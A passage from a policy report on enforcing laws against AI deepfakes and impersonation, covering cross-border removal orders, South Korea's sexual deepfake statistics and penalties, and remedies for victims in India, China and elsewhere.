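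American courts have also refused to support worldwide removal. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, in a trade secrets dispute. Within months a federal court in California relied on Section 230 to hold the order unenforceable in the United States. If the Delhi court's worldwide order survives its appeal, Meta or Google could ask an American court for the same ruling.

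Foreign claimants can obtain information in America more easily than money. Section 1782, a federal statute, lets an American court order a company to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit, and Japanese claimants regularly use it to identify anonymous posters. If the network ignored the Indian order, the singer could use the statute to get its account records, but she would need an American lawyer.

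No treaty obliges countries to respect each other's likeness rights as the Berne Convention does for copyright. The 2019 Hague convention on enforcing foreign civil judgments excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, which are the main legal bases for likeness claims. India has arrangements with some countries, including Britain and Singapore but not the United States, for enforcing awards of money, but these arrangements do not cover injunctions.

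Criminal law offers a little more. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, requires its parties to criminalize sharing intimate images without consent. Its definition covers recordings that were private when made, so it fits deepfakes poorly. The convention also provides for sharing electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. That would help against swindlers, but it would also cover royal insult under Thailand's Section 112, which carries up to 15 years. A government may refuse a request over conduct that is not a crime under its own law, but critics worry that some will not refuse.

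### The arrest of Paul Chambers

A state can punish speech on a foreign website if the accused is within its territory. Paul Chambers, an American political scientist, taught at Naresuan University in northern Thailand and studied the Thai army. A regional army commander had lawyers file a complaint against him over a short text advertising a webinar on Thailand's military and police. The text appeared on the website of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore. The charges were royal insult and breaches of the Computer Crime Act, including entering false information into a computer system.

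Chambers reported to the police on 8 April 2025, and a court refused him bail because the penalties were heavy and he was a foreigner, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Prachatai reports that he spent one night in custody, while JURIST's *Thailand prosecutors decline to indict US professor on royal defamation allegations* reports two. He then had to wear an ankle monitor. He said he had neither written nor published the text.

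Prosecutors decided in May not to indict Chambers. The police objected, but the Attorney General overruled them on 27 May, according to Thai Newsroom's *Final decision by prosecutors to drop lese majeste case against American academic* (2025). By then Chambers had lost his job and work visa, and he left the country, Reuters reported.

The Attorney General dropped the case for lack of evidence that Chambers was responsible for the text. Prachatai notes that people outside Thailand host and run the website, but the decision does not seem to have depended on that, so it offers little reassurance to an academic who really had written the notice. People are also at greater risk of being framed with a fake insult when the impersonator is abroad, out of reach of the Thai police.

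Thailand could not easily have done this to Chambers if he had lived in Singapore. Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and few other countries punish such a text. Fraud is a crime almost everywhere, so the singer's swindler is in theory at risk in Cambodia, if the police there find him and want to act.

### Platform duties, treaties or restraint

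Advocates of platform duties argue that governments should concentrate on companies, and X's compliance figures and the changes to Grok support this view. But a company's willingness to obey depends mainly on how much business it has in the country, which also leads it to obey bad orders. Facebook, for example, complied with Thailand's demand to restrict a group even though it thought the government had no right to restrict it.

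Advocates of treaties reply that hiding a clip never catches the person who made it. The defendants without addresses in Shetty's case support this point, and usually only another state's police or courts can find such people. But governments disagree about what to forbid, so a broad treaty on likeness or reputation would either fail to attract countries that protect satire or commit them to helping countries that do not.

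Some argue that each country's orders should apply only within its borders. The Ramdev posts, the forged police notice and the Thai group show how worldwide removal could suppress lawful speech. But a territorial limit is too strict for sexual fakes and scam advertisements, because geoblocking leaves the victim exposed abroad and few countries would defend the material.

Courts should probably vary the reach of an order with the kind of fake. They could order worldwide removal of sexual fakes and fraudulent endorsements regardless of where they were uploaded, which would help the singer more than the 2019 Delhi test does, and limit orders about insult, parody and politics to their own territory. A treaty could cover sexual fakes and fraudulent endorsements and provide for quick disclosure of account and payment records. India and the United States could agree to that without settling their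 differences over defamation. American platforms might still resist foreign orders, but they already have to remove intimate fakes under the Take It Down Act and would have little reason to keep them up in other countries.

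## Whether enforcement removes the fakes and protects ordinary people

Enforcement against AI impersonation works if fakes come down quickly and stay down, police or claimants find the makers, victims receive compensation, and fewer people make new fakes. Governments and platforms seldom publish those results. They publish counts of reported links and arrests, which mainly measure how much work officials did. If a regulator sends twice as many removal requests as last year, it may have become more efficient, or there may be twice as many fakes.

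South Korea has unusually detailed figures on sexual deepfakes, so it is the best place to look for signs that a strict law works.

### Removal requests and the copies that stay online

South Korea's media regulator, the Korea Communications Standards Commission, received 17,378 sexual deepfake videos for review in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). The commission seems to act on nearly all the videos it receives, since for earlier years 백미연 and 박보람 give almost identical totals for its requests to remove or block them.

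Kim Byung-joon, who leads the commission's team for preventing the spread of such material, told a forum in August 2026 that foreign sites rarely comply with such requests and that the commission has no practical way to make them. His team then asks South Korean internet providers to block the page, but the original may stay online, where anyone can copy it to a new address, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026).

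Other official totals are larger but no more informative. The state-run National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response handled more than 352,000 support cases in 2025, up from about 33,000 in 2018. More than 90% involved removal requests, according to *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026). The total covers deepfakes, hidden-camera footage and other abuse, and one video on 50 sites could presumably produce 50 requests. Police also sought the removal or blocking of 37,687 items in the six months to May 2026. They worked with the regulator and the support centre, so the three totals probably overlap.

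None of these figures show how long a video stayed up or whether it came back. An official could find out fairly cheaply by taking a random sample of reported fakes and searching for each one after a day, a week and three months, from inside the country and from abroad. There is reason to expect poor results, because the researcher 전윤정, cited by 백미연 and 박보람, lists the high share of reported material that nobody manages to delete among the support system's main failings.

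Platforms' figures have similar limits. Meta's 5.44 million restrictions in India in half a year and X's 91% compliance with Indian removal requests do not separate deepfakes from political posts or other content. To judge whether Singapore's order to Meta over advertisements impersonating ministers worked, it would help to know how many of these advertisements people there still see and how much money they lose to them.

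### Finding and punishing the makers

Between November 2024 and October 2025, South Korean police booked 3,557 people for online sex crimes, 47.8% more than a year earlier, and detained 221 of them. The Korea Herald reports that they solved 3,411 of 4,413 reported cases, or 77%. That figure includes online sex crimes other than sexual fakes, so it may not mean police have improved on 2023, when they suspended 38.2% of their investigations into sexual fakes.

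Foreign companies are a large part of the difficulty. Police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 replies (58%), according to figures presented at the August forum. A reply may contain only a false name or a throwaway address, so the share of requests that identified a suspect was probably lower. Undercover work relies less on these companies. NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026) reports that 377 undercover operations in six months led to 181 arrests, about 12% of all arrests for online sex crimes in that period.

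Most defendants avoided prison in the two studies of trial court judgments that 백미연 and 박보람 summarise. 한민경 examined 129 defendants, of whom 48.8% received suspended sentences and 22% went to prison. In the 152 judgments that 조혜민 reviewed, 47.2% of offenders received suspended sentences and 42.8% went to prison. The researchers chose their cases differently, so the higher prison share in the later study does not prove that judges became harsher. Most of the judgments were probably made under the older penalties, before the 2024 amendments.

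The studies also provide little information about teenagers. 조혜민 could identify only 15.9% of offenders as teenagers, based on remarks in the judgments about their youth, whereas teenagers make up well over half of the people police accuse. Many of the other teenagers probably went through the juvenile justice system, whose decisions such studies do not include.

한민경 also found that verdicts often depended on whether the defendant meant to distribute the fake. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that, which should make convictions easier, and one recent case suggests that it does. A graduate student from China made 1,141 sexual fakes of seven people, including colleagues in his laboratory, over six months from November 2025. His lawyer says there is no sign that he shared them. In September 2026, a Seoul court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Prosecutors have asked the appeal court for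 three years, and it is due to rule on 15 December, according to 김 (2026), in *동료 얼굴로 딥페이크 1000개 이상 만든 中 유학생⋯징역 3년 구형*.

### More offending or more reporting

The yearly figures that 백미연 and 박보람 collected from the police, the regulator and the support centre do not move together.

| Year | Reports to police | Offences in police statistics | Regulator's removal or blocking requests | Support centre's cases of faked or edited images |
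|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 | 259 | 1,913 | 176 |
| 2022 | 160 | 170 | 3,574 | 212 |
| 2023 | 180 | 168 | 7,187 | 423 |
| 2024 | 964 | 550 | 23,107 | 1,384 |

Between 2021 and 2023 the police recorded fewer offences while the regulator's requests nearly quadrupled. The police probably missed most of the growth and the regulator probably searched harder, since many victims do not know that a fake of them exists.

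All four figures jumped in 2024, and publicity explains much of the rise. In late August, news spread about Telegram chat rooms whose members shared sexual fakes of people they knew, and police announced a crackdown. According to the Phnom Penh Post's *South Korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes*, police received 921 reports between January and 14 October, 476 of them after the crackdown began. The daily average fell from 17.57 reports in the second week of September to 2.86 in late October (The Korea Times, 2024). Victims who had kept quiet probably came forward, some of them about old fakes, since offenders are unlikely to have multiplied and then stopped within six weeks.

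Offending probably rose as well. Police recorded 297 cases in the first seven months of 2024, before the August headlines, compared with 180 in all of 2023, according to OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). The monthly rate had nearly tripled. A scandal at Seoul National University had drawn attention to deepfakes earlier in the year, so publicity may account for part of this increase too.

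The amendments made the figures harder to compare. Police counted 1,553 deepfake cases between November 2024 and October 2025, and officials attributed the rise partly to easier AI tools and partly to the broader law. The 2023 figures could not include people who only watched a sexual deepfake of an adult, because that was not yet an offence. If police published viewing and possession cases separately from making and sharing cases, readers could see how much of the increase came from the new offences.

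Teenagers' share of suspects also changed, rising from 65% in 2021 to 80.8% in the first eleven months of 2024, then falling to 61.8% the following year. The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* reports that 94 of the 573 suspects in those eleven months of 2024 were aged 10 to 13, too young for criminal punishment. The number of teenage suspects kept growing, though. The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025) reports 548 in 2024 and 556 in the first eight months of 2025. The share may have fallen because the wider law brought in more adults, or because the 2024 crackdown began with classroom cases, since schools reported them first.

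The most recent figures conflict. NewsTomato reports that police found fewer deepfake sex crimes in the six months to May 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. But the regulator received about 2,170 videos a month in 2026, roughly 65% more than the monthly average for 2025. Both could be true if fewer South Koreans were making fakes while a small number of sites, perhaps abroad, posted many more. The police figure could also have fallen because news coverage had declined since 2024.

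Comparisons over several years can also mislead. The support centre helped 3,052 victims aged 19 or younger in 2025, nearly 30 times as many as in 2018, but it only opened in 2018. The number rose about 6% from 2024, when the centre helped about 2,870 people of that age. Japanese police handled more than 110 cases in 2025 in which somebody had used generative AI or similar tools to sexually alter a child's picture, and they said in their summary for that year that there may be hidden cases. Japan may have far less of this abuse than South Korea, but it may also record less of it, because South Korea's support centre helps victims who might never go to the police.

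### Whether the new penalties deterred anyone

No published study appears to measure whether South Korea's 2024 amendments deterred people from making sexual deepfakes.

Individual cases can show that the penalties do not deter everyone, but nobody can count the people who considered making a fake and decided not to. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) describes a Seoul officer who, over more than two years in the force, allegedly made more than 400 fakes of people he knew. Police arrested him in September 2026. Edaily's *공소청, 성착취물 제작·유포한 현직 경찰 구속기소* (2026) reports that before he joined, prosecutors had given him a suspended indictment for a similar offence, meaning that they chose not to put him on trial. If the accusations are true, neither that warning nor the heavier penalties stopped him.

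A penalty also deters only people who know about it. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told the August forum that many young suspects treated the fakes as entertainment and said they had not realised how serious the offence was. 백미연 and 박보람 think a 2024 education ministry survey points the other way, because most students knew that such fakes are wrong and criminal. Both sources could be biased, since suspects have a reason to plead ignorance and students know which answer the ministry expects. Edaily's *가짜라 피해 없다?* (2026) reports that speakers at a Seoul event in November 2026 offered a possible middle position, that offenders may know the rule and still believe a fake picture harms nobody. The speakers recommended correcting that belief to prevent reoffending.

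A study that could measure deterrence would need to do the following:

1. Choose a fixed list of websites and chat channels, and count new sexual fakes each week by the date somebody uploaded them, not the date somebody complained.
2. Count fakes of people from South Korea and from a country whose law did not change at the same time, such as Japan.
3. Compare the two trends before and after 16 October 2024, when South Korea's viewing offence took effect.
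4. Survey a representative sample of teenagers and adults anonymously every year about whether they have made, watched or appeared in such fakes.

If fakes of South Koreans fell after October 2024 while fakes of Japanese people kept rising, South Korea's change in the law would be a plausible cause. A survey would also cover fakes that their makers never post. Researchers could recover some old upload dates from archives, but they cannot go back and survey people before the law changed. Denmark's government could still run a survey beforehand, because its bill has not yet taken effect.

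Under the amendments, a researcher in South Korea who opened and saved thousands of sexual fakes to count them might commit the offence being studied, so the regulator would probably have to do the counting unless legislators added an exemption.

### The women cricketers who did not sue

Lawsuits are an even poorer measure of how well the law protects people, because most victims never bring one. Soon after India's women's cricket team won the 2025 World Cup, brands published AI-made pictures of the players to join in the celebration. One widely shared picture showed the captain, Harmanpreet Kaur, in bed with the trophy beside her. *Combatting AI deepfakes to safeguard Indian cricketers' image rights* (Sebastian and Vaidyanathan, 2026) reports that no legal action followed.

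The players had better claims than many of the celebrities who have gone to the Delhi High Court, because the publishers were identifiable companies, the purpose was commercial, and millions of people knew the players' faces. Sebastian and Vaidyanathan suggest that athletes see little money in such claims and that feeling violated is not enough to make them sue. They also point out that each free AI picture undercuts the exclusivity that a player sells to her real sponsors.

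Most of these players are short of money, although investors paid about 47 billion rupees (US$485 million) for the teams in India's Women's Premier League in 2023. At the 2026 auction the highest-paid player, Smriti Mandhana, received 34 million rupees (about US$347,000), but many domestic players received 1 million (about US$10,000). A commercial suit in Delhi could easily cost a domestic player more than she would recover for a picture that people forget within a week. She may also be hoping for sponsorship from the company that posted it.

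But poverty doesn't explain why Mandhana or Kaur didn't sue. Some players may have enjoyed the pictures, or judged that suing a company for congratulating them would look bad. Male cricketers such as Yuvraj Singh did sue in 2026, but over merchandise and other material, so they faced a different choice.

Some disputes end without a lawsuit. In 2021 the agency representing the badminton player PV Sindhu objected when brands that had not sponsored her used her success in congratulatory posts. Sebastian and Vaidyanathan think the parties probably settled. A letter from an agency costs much less than a suit, but a player on the minimum price is unlikely to have an agency. Sebastian and Vaidyanathan want more discussion of collective rights. A players' association could, for instance, license pictures of the whole team and complain on everyone's behalf, which would spread the cost and spare any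 one player confronting a sponsor.

### The Peach Blossom Hairpin complaints

People much less famous than the cricketers got a quicker result in China. In late March 2026 several bloggers, including models and enthusiasts of traditional Chinese dress, accused the AI-generated series *Peach Blossom Hairpin* of copying their faces, outfits and make-up. The platform Hongguo removed the series and banned the producer from uploading for 15 days, because the producer had not proved that it complied with the rules on faces. *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights* (Cao, 2026) describes the dispute.

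None of the bloggers had to go to court first, and Hongguo made the producer show that it had permission. That process is much easier for an ordinary person than a lawsuit like the one the voice actor in Chengdu lost without ever learning what data the company had used. It may also have given the bloggers more than a judge would, because a claim over outfits and make-up alone would probably have failed, judging by the costume blogger Liao's case.

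The penalty was light, however. According to Cao, AI has cut the production time of a short drama to between three and seven days, and the cost of an episode from 50,000 yuan to 5,000 (about US$730). A producer could therefore make about two to five new dramas during a 15-day upload ban. The bloggers also received no compensation from the removal.

In the first quarter of 2026, Hongguo removed 1,718 animated short dramas for breaking its rules, including 670 that it suspected of using people's faces without consent. These figures are more specific than most platforms offer, but they don't show how many dramas with copied faces remained, how many people had watched the 670, or how many producers uploaded a revised version.

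How quickly platforms remove fakes matters more than how many they remove. Zheng Ning, a legal scholar at the Communication University of China, told Cao that many platforms act only after a complaint, when a series has already gained a huge audience and earned substantial revenue. In another case that March, an AI fantasy drama with over 23 million views had used the likeness of a model called Ma and a photographer's make-up design without permission, according to their complaints. The platform took it down, and the two settled with the other side for an undisclosed sum. At present the producer may keep what it earned before the complaint. A platform could discourage such copying by withholding a drama's revenue until the dispute ends and using it to pay the person copied.

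### Remedies for people without an agency

An entertainment company can pay lawyers to pursue offenders one after another. SM Entertainment announced in April 2026 that 12 people who had targeted its artists had received prison sentences, according to *SM Entertainment Says 12 Deepfake Offenders Got Prison Terms* (Kang, 2026). In India, even a claimant with good lawyers may get only part of what she asks for. Janhvi Kapoor listed 6,884 links, which most people could not have compiled, and the judge ordered the immediate removal of 552.

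Criminal law reaches ordinary victims when the maker is somebody they know, and these victims often have a good idea whom to report. Of the cases 조혜민 studied, 40.3% involved acquaintances, 6.9% a current or former partner and 25.8% a celebrity. Edaily's *디지털 성범죄 가해자 42%가 ‘전 애인’…친밀관계 성폭력 ‘경고등’* (2026) reports that former partners account for 42% of offenders in gender ministry data, but that figure combines secret filming with fakes, and former partners have far more opportunity to film.

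The system can then work quickly. A high school student in South Chungcheong Province allegedly made and shared sexual deepfakes of three classmates in May 2026. By late July, police had analysed his phone and sent the case to prosecutors, and a school committee had ordered him to change schools, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026). The three girls did not need money or a lawyer, but they still had to live for weeks with classmates who might have seen the pictures.

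Compensation is much rarer than punishment. The graduate student who made 1,141 fakes deposited 49 million won (about US$33,000) with the court for his seven victims, an average of 7 million won each. His lawyer cited the deposit as a reason for leniency, but the victims refused the money. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* reports that in September 2025 an Australian federal court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 (about US$225,000) for posting deepfakes of several prominent women. That payment was a penalty, which goes to the state. The 250,000 yuan that the voice actor Yin won in Beijing is one of the few substantial awards to someone who was not a celebrity, and Yin had traceable companies to sue.

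Many victims want the material gone more than they want money. In the education ministry's 2024 survey, 85% of students said victims need help removing the fakes, and 74.2% said they need a fast investigation. Pressian's *디지털 성범죄 대응, 차단 넘어 피해자 회복에 초점 맞춰야* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the government concentrates on blocking and does too little to help victims recover. One victim, whose account 백미연 and 박보람 reproduce, left her job after colleagues spread word of a secretly filmed video of her. Someone whose colleagues believe a fake could suffer in the same way, and removing the fake would not bring the job back.

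A narrator whose voice a company has cloned gets less help than any of these people. South Korea's support centre files removal requests for free, but only for sexual material, so her main option is a tort suit at her own expense. Extending the service to commercial clones would cost the government more, but the centre's staff already know how to trace copies and write to platforms. They would need a way to check that the voice was hers, which is harder than recognising a face.
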